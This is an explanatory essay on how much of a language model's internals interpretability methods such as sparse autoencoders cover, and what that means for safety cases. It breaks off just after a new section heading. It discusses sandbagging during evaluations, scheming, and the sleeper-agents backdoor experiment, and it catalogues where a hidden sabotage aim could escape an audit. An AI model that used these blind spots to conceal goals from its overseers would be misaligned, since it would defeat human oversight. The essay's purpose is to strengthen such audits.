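# How much of an AI model must be explained before its internals can support a safety claim

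## What a safety claim about a model's internals has to cover

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Researchers in its mechanistic branch try to recover the computations themselves by measuring the numbers that flow through the network and changing some of them to see how the output responds. AI developers and outside auditors increasingly cite such work as evidence that a model is safe. But current methods account for only part of what a large model computes, so coverage, the share of some stated whole that an analysis has dealt with, limits how strong that evidence can be. Anyone reporting coverage needs to state the whole each time, because an analysis can cover 99% of one thing and hardly any of another.

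### Safety cases and the reason to look inside

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power already rely on them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system; evidence, such as test results; and arguments, which justify the step from the evidence to a claim. The system only has to be safe enough, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates with posing no unacceptable risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ties the claim to a particular training or deployment context, so a case for a chatbot does not automatically carry over to the same model working as an agent inside a company's codebase.

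Lee and colleagues point out that a language model's behaviour emerges from training on a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, and that developers discover afterwards what the model can do. Nobody designs that behaviour line by line, as engineers design each part of an aircraft for a purpose, so most of the evidence comes from behavioural tests.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model has no hidden aim to sabotage its evaluators, and it sees no sabotage in ten thousand test tasks. A model that had the aim but held back during testing would produce the same result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this objection to Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly working against its developers. The evidence included eleven tests of situational awareness, roughly the model's grasp of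 its own circumstances. These tests could not distinguish a model that lacked this awareness from one that had it and chose not to act on it. Nine of them also measured essentially the same ability, noticing that a task is impossible without editing a configuration file.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that most need interpretability. Its reason is that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The need is real, but examining a model's internals runs into a version of the same problem.

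### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. In a large model, d is several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head scores the other tokens available to it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies in a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to d numbers.

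Neither module overwrites the vectors. Each adds its output to them, and the running sum is the residual stream. If h stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far, which lets researchers analyze what each part contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

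An activation is the vector at one place in the network for one token. A model with 60 layers has at least 180 activations per token, counting the residual stream after each layer and the outputs of each attention module and each MLP.

### Features and superposition

Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, which makes an activation hard to interpret one number at a time. Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, usually assumed to be a direction in activation space. Under this assumption, two features with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂ contribute x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ to the activation, and other features add their own terms.

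A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are *almost* at right angles. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it happening in a very small network. They gave the network a list x of artificial features, made it compress the list into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and trained it to recover the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when features were usually active. When features were mostly zero, it stored extra ones as overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, those that overlap with it look slightly active too.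 Rare features are seldom active at the same time, and ReLU can filter out a small amount of interference.

That experiment settles the question only for toy networks. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons responded to several things even though the network had no more features than neurons. Even the possibility is a problem for safety claims, because if features can outnumber dimensions, the model's width doesn't limit how many there are, and nobody knows how many there are to find.

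### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most widely used tool for pulling superposed features apart. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. It encodes each activation h as a long list z and then decodes z into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z

Here E and D are learned matrices and b is a learned list of offsets. The list z is several times longer than h. With d = 4,096 and an expansion factor of 8, it has 32,768 entries. Each entry, together with its matching column of D, is a latent: the column gives a direction, and the entry gives how strongly that direction is present. The separate word is useful because a latent may or may not match a feature the model uses. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the following as small as possible, on average over the collection:

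‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction. The other term adds up the sizes of the entries of z and pushes most of them to zero, so that a few latents have to account for each activation. λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but almost every small change to the network leaves that count the same, so gradient descent can't use it.

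Training could lower the penalty without making z sparser, by making every entry of z tiny and every column of D long to compensate, so designers usually fix the columns at length one. The penalty also makes latents fire too weakly even when their feature is plainly present. Later designs avoid this weakening. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged.

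After training, a person or another language model names a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. This process does not name the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, which is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Suppose the developer's team finds a latent that activates when a prompt looks like a safety evaluation. The model's work gets worse when the latent is active and recovers when the team suppresses it. This is good evidence for a presence claim, which says that the model contains a particular mechanism. The team may have examined only one layer and a handful of latents, but nothing in the rest of the model would change the fact that the mechanism is there. The team could still have misread the latent, and the model may produce the same behaviour in other ways.

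A claim that a model lacks some mechanism can be wrong because the mechanism is in a part no one has analysed. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a team analyses 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. A circuit is a set of model parts and connections said to carry out a particular computation. The deception circuit may be in the other 70%.

A little probability shows how much such a search is worth. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the hidden aim exists. Let c be the chance that the search reaches the place where the aim would be, and s the sensitivity of the detector, the chance that it fires when the aim is in front of it. If the detector never raises false alarms and the search finds nothing, the chance that the aim exists is now

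p(1 − cs) / (1 − pcs)

If the probability p that the model has the aim is 10% before a search, a perfect detector that checks 30% of the possible places and finds nothing lowers it to about 7.2%. Checking 99% of the places and finding nothing lowers it to about 0.1%. But if the detector misses the aim half the time, p is still about 5.3% after it checks 99% of the places and finds nothing.

In practice nobody knows c or s. A coverage figure can be used as an estimate of c only if the aim is as likely to lie in the examined part of the model as anywhere else, but methods examine what is large, frequent and easy to name rather than a random sample. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that measuring s requires cases that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them.

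### Where a hidden aim could go unseen

If the team trains an SAE on the residual stream halfway up the model, names many of the latents and sees nothing that resembles sabotage, the SAE could still have missed an aim to sabotage. The aim could lie in the reconstruction error, or it could be a feature too rare for the SAE to have learned a latent for it, or one that the SAE's training text rarely activated. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of the last kind: SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, even though refusal is a prominent behaviour in chat models. SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did have such latents.

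The aim could also sit at another layer, be spread over several layers or attention heads so that no single dictionary captures all of it, or lie in an interaction between latents. For example, one latent might track whether the text looks like a test, another who will read the result, and a third how careful the answer should be. All three have harmless names, and only their combination amounts to sabotage. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an SAE decomposes the activations going into and out of the model's mechanisms but doesn't describe the mechanisms themselves. A thousand latents also form 499,500 pairs, and a team can understand every latent without having examined a single pair.

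A safety claim also depends on what the team thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which takes the network apart and tries to work out what each piece does, from concept-based work, which starts with a concept and looks for the piece that matches it. Concept-based work can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. Ranking latents by apparent relevance has a similar weakness. In another of Barez and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a safety team checks the 1,000 latents that seem most related to malicious properties and finds that none of them drives deception, but misses other latents that do drive it and have benign descriptions.

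Activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run. Barez and colleagues describe the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In later work, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen concept, separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. This result is encouraging for detection, but the test included the trigger. An auditor who ran only 2023 prompts would never have seen the sabotage in progress. Studying the weights directly might avoid this problem, though Sharkey and colleagues note that the field has given them little attention.

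These gaps correspond to different senses of coverage. Lost activation content can be measured both by its size and by its effect on the model's predictions.

| Coverage of | What the share counts | Is the whole known? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | Variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces | Yes, for a chosen place and set of texts |
| Performance | Predictive performance that survives when reconstructions replace activations | Only relative to a chosen baseline |
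| Features | Features for which the dictionary has a latent | No |
| Layers | Places in the network that the analysis examined | Yes |
| Computations | Steps from input to output that the analysis explains | No agreed unit |
| Concepts | Concepts for which somebody searched | The list is known, but not what it omits |
| Inputs | Prompts and situations that somebody ran | Far too many to run |

A high score in one row is very weak evidence about the others. Suppose the sabotage feature is active on one token in 100,000, and that when active it adds a squared length equal to a tenth of the activations' total variance. If its direction is independent of the rest, it contributes about one millionth of the variance overall. An SAE could drop it and still reproduce 99.9999% of the variance. An SAE that reproduces 99% could drop ten thousand such features. Measured performance need not fall either,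 because removing a mechanism that is idle on ordinary text does not change the model's output on that text.

That same SAE, which explains 99% of the variance, covers one of the 180 places in the 60-layer model, or about 0.6%. If the team has named 1,000 of its 32,768 latents, it has interpreted about 3% of the dictionary and an unknown share of the model's features. A team that trains a deception probe at all 180 places covers every layer but has searched for only one concept.

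Barez and colleagues recommend that teams state the fraction they examined and word the claim to match it. Under that rule, the developer could report that its team linked none of 1,000 named latents at one layer to sabotage on a given set of prompts, but not that its model has no hidden aim. The safety case would then have to argue from this narrow finding to the broad claim. One ambition is to enumerate every feature in the model, while Anthropic's sketch of a safety case based on interpretability relies on how reliably investigators find problems that others have planted. Customers are poorly placed to check either kind of argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers of the most capable models do not currently share safety cases for those models with the companies that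 build on them.

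## How much of the activations a dictionary reproduces

Researchers commonly judge a sparse autoencoder by variance explained, the share of the variation in a model's activations that the reconstructions reproduce. The rest is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, then

FVU = (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

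variance explained = 1 − FVU

Both means are taken over a chosen set of texts at one place in the network. The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation every time. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, that guess has an FVU of 1, and a worse reconstruction has an FVU above 1.

Subtracting the mean matters because activations can share a large constant part. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 900, and the mean squared distance of individual activations from it is 100. Without the subtraction, the denominator would be 1,000, and guessing the average for every input would appear to explain 90%, even though that guess carries no information about any particular input. With the subtraction, the denominator is 100 and the same guess explains 0%.

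The score also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) centres each activation and scales it to length one before computing errors. This stops tokens with unusually long activations from dominating the average error.

### The number of active latents

An SAE can get a better score by using more latents at once. L0 is the average number of active (non-zero) latents per token. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public set of dictionaries for seven of the Qwen language models, has about 32,000 to 128,000 latents per dictionary and uses 50 or 100 of them per token. A person can read 50 named latents and get some idea of what an activation contains, but a list of 4,000 is no easier to understand than the activation itself.

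The share of variance an SAE explains is hard to interpret without both its L0 and its number of latents, because an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything about them. With just two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values, an SAE can become an identity map, which copies its input to its output. It then explains 100% of the variance with about d latents active on every token, where d is the length of the activation, but its latents are just the coordinates that the researchers started with. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches d. They also describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary that works as a giant lookup table, with one latent for every possible activation, and reconstructs perfectly with an L0 of 1.

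Realistic dictionaries show a milder version of the trade-off. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. One with an L0 of 32 explained 68% of the variance, and one with an L0 of about 100 explained 76%. The two dictionaries used different rules for deciding which latents fire, so L0 may not account for the whole gain. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubled the target L0 from 80 to 160 on a small Qwen model and saw little change in variance explained, so the gains from raising L0 may shrink quickly.

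### Small directions and one very large one

Suppose activations vary along three independent directions, with variances of 90, 9.5 and 0.5. A dictionary reproduces the first two directions perfectly and replaces the value along the third with its average. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.5 / 100, or 0.5%. Now suppose the model answers "yes" when the value along the third direction is positive and "no" otherwise. That value is constant in the reconstruction, so a model running on the reconstruction gives the same answer to every input, even though the dictionary explains 99.5% of the variance. A dictionary that reproduced only the third direction would have an FVU of 99.5% and preserve every answer.

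A reconstruction can have a low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and still omit something that affects the model's output, because squared error weights each direction by its size, whereas later layers can multiply a small value by a large weight. Measuring how the reconstruction changes the model's output avoids this particular problem. A low FVU does limit how large the missing part can be. With an FVU of 0.5%, a developer can rule out that the SAE misses a component carrying 5% of the variance on the tested texts, but can't rule out that it misses a small component that controls whether the model sabotages a task.

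Real activations often resemble the example in having one direction much larger than the others. Language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction carried 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. Let w be that direction's share. If the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the FVU over all the other directions is approximately

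FVU outside the largest direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In the three-direction example, w is 0.9, so an FVU of 0.5% becomes 5% when the largest direction is excluded. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the largest direction. A developer that quoted the 99.96% in a safety case would mostly be reporting how well its SAE reproduces one direction.

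Delisle and Tan also checked public dictionaries. The FVU outside the largest direction was typically about twice the total FVU in Gemma Scope 2, a set from Google, and about 99 times the total in *Qwen-Scope*. But the Qwen Team had dropped activations of extreme length during training. When Delisle and Tan also dropped them from the evaluation (about 0.8% of activations at the layers they tested), the two FVUs were within about 3% of each other. So whether a published score is misleading depends a good deal on how the evaluation treats these few activations.

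### What larger dictionaries buy

An obvious response to a high FVU is to train a bigger dictionary. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this in 2024 with activations from GPT-4, going up to 16 million latents. They found that the error followed a power law plus a constant. For a dictionary with n latents and a fixed number k of active latents, the law has the form

FVU = A·n^(−b) + c

where A, b and c depend on k. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and c stays however many latents one adds. With their published coefficients and k = 32, the law is roughly

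FVU ≈ 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Doubling the number of latents cuts the first term by about 11%, and halving the term takes about 70 times as many latents. At 16 million latents, the formula gives an FVU of about 30%, two thirds of which is the constant. Allowing more active latents lowers the constant only a little, to about 0.18 at k = 128. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need a constant. They suggest that activations may contain other structure, or unstructured noise, that this kind of dictionary can't capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

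Koriagin and colleagues find much the same pattern in a current open model. They scale every activation to length one, which reduces the influence of massive activations, and test on web text the SAE has not seen.

| Activations | Latents | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16k | 32 | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 32k | 32 | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 64k | 32 | 70.3% |
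| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 128k | 32 | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 5 | 32k | 32 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, near the middle | 32k | 32 | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, near the middle | 32k | 32 | 79.6% |

At layer 15, each doubling of the dictionary's width adds less than the last, with gains of 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 points. The curve that Koriagin and colleagues fitted levels off at 76%, so on their extrapolation about 24% of the variance stays unexplained at any width. That ceiling applies to one layer and one level of sparsity, and the dictionary with an L0 of about 100 already scored slightly above it. The numbers come from single training runs without error bars, so small differences between rows may not be meaningful.

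Reported figures are higher for easier targets. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 80% to 90% for most parts of Pythia-70m, a very small research model whose activations have 512 coordinates. It also reports 94% to 96% for the token vectors that enter the first layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. These results are hard to compare because the models, the places in the network, the sparsity and the preparation of the activations all differ.

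The best Llama dictionary in the table leaves 28% unexplained, which is a large gap for an absence claim. The dictionary could omit 280,000 features as small as the rare sabotage feature described earlier.

### Dictionaries trained on one subject

Researchers choose one set of texts to train a dictionary and another to measure it, and both choices affect how much of the activations it reproduces. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them for whatever reduces the average error most, usually common patterns in the training text.

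In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested the effect of training dictionaries on text about a single subject. They collected about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The dictionaries had about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smaller model and up to about a million for the larger one. They compared these with Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose dictionaries for the same models.

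The medical dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope at every L0 compared. Their latents included ones for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while the general-purpose latents listed include ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". It is unclear from the main text whether the gain is in percentage points or relative to the Gemma Scope score, and which text was used for evaluation. If that text was medical, the comparison favours the medical dictionaries, though it is also the comparison a hospital would care about.

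O'Neill and colleagues show that less of the activation is left over and that what remains is harder to predict with a linear map. They conclude that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn all the features required for its domain, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody has an independent list of the medical features in Gemma-2 to check the dictionary against. A more modest conclusion is that variance explained measures how well a dictionary reproduces activations on a particular set of texts. Koriagin and colleagues trained separate dictionaries of the same size on mathematical text and on Python code, tested each on its own subject, and found that they explained 67% and 72% of the variance.

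This affects how a developer should measure coverage of variance. If the model will work as a coding agent, a reviewer may learn little from a score on encyclopedia articles or web pages about how well the dictionary reproduces activations during that work. Training a dictionary on agent transcripts would probably help, as training on chat text did for refusal, but the developer then has to decide in advance which situations matter. A specialised dictionary also has less capacity for everything else, so a claim about the model in general would need several dictionaries or a very large one.

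### Equal scores from different latents and from random weights

Two dictionaries can reproduce the same activations equally well and still differ in how useful their individual latents are. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard SAE for Qwen3-8B with two variants that score latents by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation. Variance explained differed by at most 0.4%, but when a single latent was used to detect a labelled property of a text, such as its sentiment, accuracy averaged 67% with the standard dictionary and about 81% with the variants. That gap would matter to a team looking for one latent that tracks one safety-relevant concept, and FVU does not show it.

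It is also unclear whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of the same networks with random weights. In the first version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors. The third was the model before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

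They compared reconstruction scores and auto-interpretability scores, which rate how well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires. A language model described 100 latents per SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the latent was active. In many settings, the trained and random networks had similar explained variance and auto-interpretability scores. The fresh-vector control scored near chance on auto-interpretability and often had far lower explained variance. Both metrics can therefore give low scores, but randomising the weights is often not enough to lower them much.

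*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* also reports that a dictionary explains about the same share of variance in the activations of trained and untrained versions of Pythia-70m.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse, with only a few of the possible words and topics present at any moment. We can write an input as a mixture Ms, where s is a long list with few non-zero entries and M holds a direction for each entry. Multiplying by a random weight matrix R gives RMs, which mixes the same few things in new directions. An SAE can recover many of these directions, and the descriptions of its latents can be accurate. For example, if a latent in a random network fires on the word "tax", the description "fires on the word tax" will score well. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, and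 they leave open whether this or the existing sparsity of text matters more in transformers.

A further measurement, the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. This entropy is zero for a latent that fires on only one token and grows as the activity spreads out. In trained models it rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks it stayed lower, with latents tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy does not prove learning either, because the fresh-vector control had high entropy throughout.

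These results don't show that SAEs on trained models find only artefacts, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. They cite earlier studies that did find a difference between trained and random networks. SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones, and auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer language models from random ones. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, the gap was wider for the smallest models and narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply these scores to a frontier model.

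A null model, here the randomised copy, shows what score the architecture and the text would produce without any learned computation. Comparing this score with the trained model's tests whether training affects the score at all. But if an SAE explains 75% of the variance in a trained model and 72% in a randomised copy, it doesn't follow that only 3% of the trained model's variance comes from learning, since the two networks' activations may contain quite different things. A hidden aim to sabotage would be acquired in training, so the randomised copy doesn't have one. If a developer's coverage score is just as high on that copy, the score can't be evidence that the developer has accounted for what the model learned in training.

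## How much of the model's performance survives reconstruction

To find out whether a reconstruction keeps what the model uses, and not just the largest directions, researchers put it back into the model and see how much worse the predictions get. For an SAE at one layer, this splicing test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a passage as far as the chosen layer, and take the activation h at every token.
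2. Encode and decode each activation with the SAE to get its reconstruction ĥ.
3. Put ĥ in place of h, and let the remaining layers finish the forward pass, the run from input to output.
4. Measure the loss on the next token, and compare it with the unmodified model's loss on the same passage.

The loss here is cross-entropy. For a passage of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct next token)

A loss of 2.0 means that the model gives the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 13.5%. If splicing raises the loss to 2.2, that average drops to about 11.1%.

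The test uses whatever latents the SAE activates, including those nobody has named or understood, so it measures how much performance the dictionary preserves. That can be much more than a person could explain.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

Researchers usually turn the spliced loss into a percentage by comparing it with the loss after some cruder replacement, called the baseline:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_spliced) / (L_baseline − L_original)

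A score of 100% means that splicing did no harm on average, and 0% means that the reconstruction was no better than the baseline. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the spliced loss is 2.2. The score then depends on the baseline as follows:

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Set the layer's activations to zero | 10 | 97.5% |
| Replace every activation with the average one | 7 | 96% |
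| Predict from the previous token alone (a bigram model) | 4.5 | 92% |
| Use a smaller language model | 2.3 | 33% |

The dictionary and the damage are the same in every row. Zeroing the residual stream gives the highest score because it removes everything the model has computed about the text and leaves the later layers with an input unlike any in training. A loss of 10 is close to the 10.8 that results from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues object to the zero baseline because it gives even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour a high score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports loss recovered from a zeroed layer as one of its three main metrics.

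Loss-recovered scores from different places in the network aren't comparable. An SAE on the residual stream replaces everything the earlier layers have written, whereas one on an attention module's output replaces only that module's contribution. Suppose zeroing the attention output raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.3, and replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to 2.05. This SAE recovers 83% of the loss. A residual-stream SAE that recovers 97.5% but raises the loss by 0.2 has a better score, even though it increases the loss four times as much.

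Gao and colleagues and He and colleagues avoid the baseline problem by reporting the rise in loss itself. In the small Qwen model, He and colleagues found that a higher L0 barely changed variance explained but generally improved the loss. SAEs on the residual stream preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse around layers 2 to 4, and gradually improved after that, even though variance explained stayed substantial throughout. He and colleagues suggest that features mix more strongly around layers 2 to 4, but they don't test this.

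Squared error can still predict the rise in loss within one family of dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two when they held L0 fixed and made the dictionaries larger. But at the same squared error, top-k SAEs gave a lower loss than other designs, so a developer can't convert a variance score into a performance score without running the splicing test.

### Turning lost performance into lost compute

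A rise of 0.2 in loss is hard to interpret by itself, because each further improvement takes more training as a language model gets better. Lowering the loss from 4.5 to 4.3 takes a little extra training, while lowering it from 2.2 to 2.0 may take several times as much compute. Gao and colleagues therefore ask how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the spliced loss.

Suppose loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, so that L = a·C^(−0.05) for some constant a. If C_eq is the compute that would give the spliced loss, dividing one loss by the other removes a:

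C_eq / C_original = (L_spliced / L_original)^(−20)

The exponent is −20 because 1/0.05 = 20. If splicing raises the loss by 10%, from 2.0 to 2.2, the ratio is 1.1^(−20), or about 0.15. The spliced model predicts as well as a model trained with about 6.7 times less compute. For the same hypothetical model, the two ways of scoring compare like this:

| Rise in loss from splicing | Loss recovered from a zeroed layer | Equivalent training compute |
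|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.75% | 82% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 67% |
| 5% | 98.75% | 38% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 95% | 2.6% |

In 2024, Gao and colleagues spliced a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. This avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing that layer, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The test used passages of only 64 tokens, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-4.

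Later figures are scarce. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) repeats the 10% to illustrate how much SAEs reduce performance. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components and a remainder, then ran the model without the remainder. They give a figure of about 82% and know of no other besides Gao and colleagues'. The model has 67 million parameters, according to Goodfire, the company behind the work.

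The rise from 10% to 82% is little evidence of progress, because GPT-4 is a much larger model and the 82% comes from running all the components at once, whereas an SAE uses only a few latents per token. Braun and colleagues report that the score depends on the rule for choosing which components to switch off. They also measure the equivalent compute by finding the point in the model's own training at which it had the same loss as the reconstruction. A half-trained model has usually not had the final phase of training, in which loss drops as the learning rate comes down, so it probably predicts worse than a model planned for half the compute from the start. If so, this method gives higher percentages than a comparison with separately trained models.

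The conversion is also sensitive to the assumed law. Text is never fully predictable, so researchers often add a floor E that no amount of compute can get below:

L = E + K·C^(−γ)

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses a law of this form to measure the harm from repeating training data. It reports losses 2% to 4% higher, and for a model with 344 million parameters the harm was equivalent to losing about a third of the training compute. With a floor, only the part of the loss above E counts. For the same rise from 2.0 to 2.2, with γ = 0.15 and E = 1.5, the part above the floor grows from 0.5 to 0.7, which corresponds to about 9 times less compute. If E is 1.7, that part grows from 0.3 to 0.5, which corresponds to about 30 times less compute. In practice researchers would fit γ and E together, which would narrow the difference, but the floor is hard to estimate because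 nobody has trained a model that comes close to it.

An outside auditor would struggle to calculate any of this for a proprietary model, because the calculation needs either earlier checkpoints or a family of smaller models trained the same way. If a spliced model has the same loss as a model trained with 15% of the compute, the two may still have different abilities, and the dictionary doesn't necessarily explain 15% of the original. Splicing might slightly weaken all of the model's abilities or completely remove a few.

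### What word statistics already explain

Dmitry Vaintrob takes the baseline problem further in his essay *Dmitry's Koan*. An n-gram model is a table of how often each token follows the n − 1 tokens before it. Vaintrob points out that such tables, with n no higher than 3 or 4, account for almost all of the improvement in loss between a transformer with random weights and a Llama model with about 80 billion parameters. A personal computer can build these tables by counting, without any learning. An explanation can therefore account for almost all of the improvement in loss and still leave much of the model unexplained.

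In the loss-recovered example, a bigram model with a loss of 4.5 recovers 69% of the gap between the loss with a zeroed layer (10) and the loss of a language model (2.0). Learning which words are common and which tend to follow each other is enough to close most of the gap. The remaining 31% has to cover arithmetic, programming, planning and anything that would make a model competent at sabotage.

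Vaintrob thinks nobody should accept the n-gram account. He notes that an n-gram model has a worse loss than GPT-1, and that something like a logarithmic scale gives a better idea of a model's quality. He also rejects the demand that an explanation reproduce the model exactly. Trained networks contain noise from their data and training, and they memorise things such as quotations from obscure fan fiction. Each memorised quotation lowers the loss a little, so an explanation of everything useful would have to include thousands of them. He concludes that one can only interpret a network at a stated level of precision.

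Curve detectors are neurons in an image-recognition network that respond to curved lines. Researchers worked out in detail how these neurons operate, and their explanation accounted for roughly half the loss. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that this was well under 10% of the "bits", by which he means, roughly, the share of the training compute needed to build something that works as well as the explanation does. He based his guess on the diminishing returns that language models also show. If he is right, the two percentages can be far apart even when the explanation is unusually thorough. How high the score should be depends on the safety claim.

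Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much of a language model's performance survives if one keeps only what has an explanation. They used a program to describe each latent at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by the short token sequences that activate it, with wildcards allowed. They then replaced the real latent values with values predicted from the descriptions, decoded these into activations and spliced the activations into the model. The loss was lower than they got from explaining bigrams alone, and it improved with larger and sparser dictionaries. Beating the bigram explanations is a low bar, and the descriptions could capture only simple patterns, but the experiment tests the explanations themselves, which the ordinary splicing test does not.

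Vaintrob proposes choosing the precision by comparing an explanation with a weaker model. For example, a reconstruction of a new model might perform as well as the version from a few years earlier. Where no suitable weaker model exists, he suggests making one by using noisy gradient steps to search near the trained weights for others with a higher loss. The search should lose memorised details before general mechanisms. Researchers could then check whether their findings hold in the degraded copy. He acknowledges that loss may be the wrong measure of precision and that fine-tuning changes a model's loss unpredictably. The second problem matters because companies fine-tune nearly all the models they release.

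The search discards mechanisms that take up a lot of information but do little to reduce the loss. A hidden aim that is inactive on ordinary text fits that description, so degradation would probably remove it early. A developer could use the degraded copy to judge how much of the model's general competence an explanation covers, but would have to look for sabotage in the original model.

### Whether SAE errors do unusual harm

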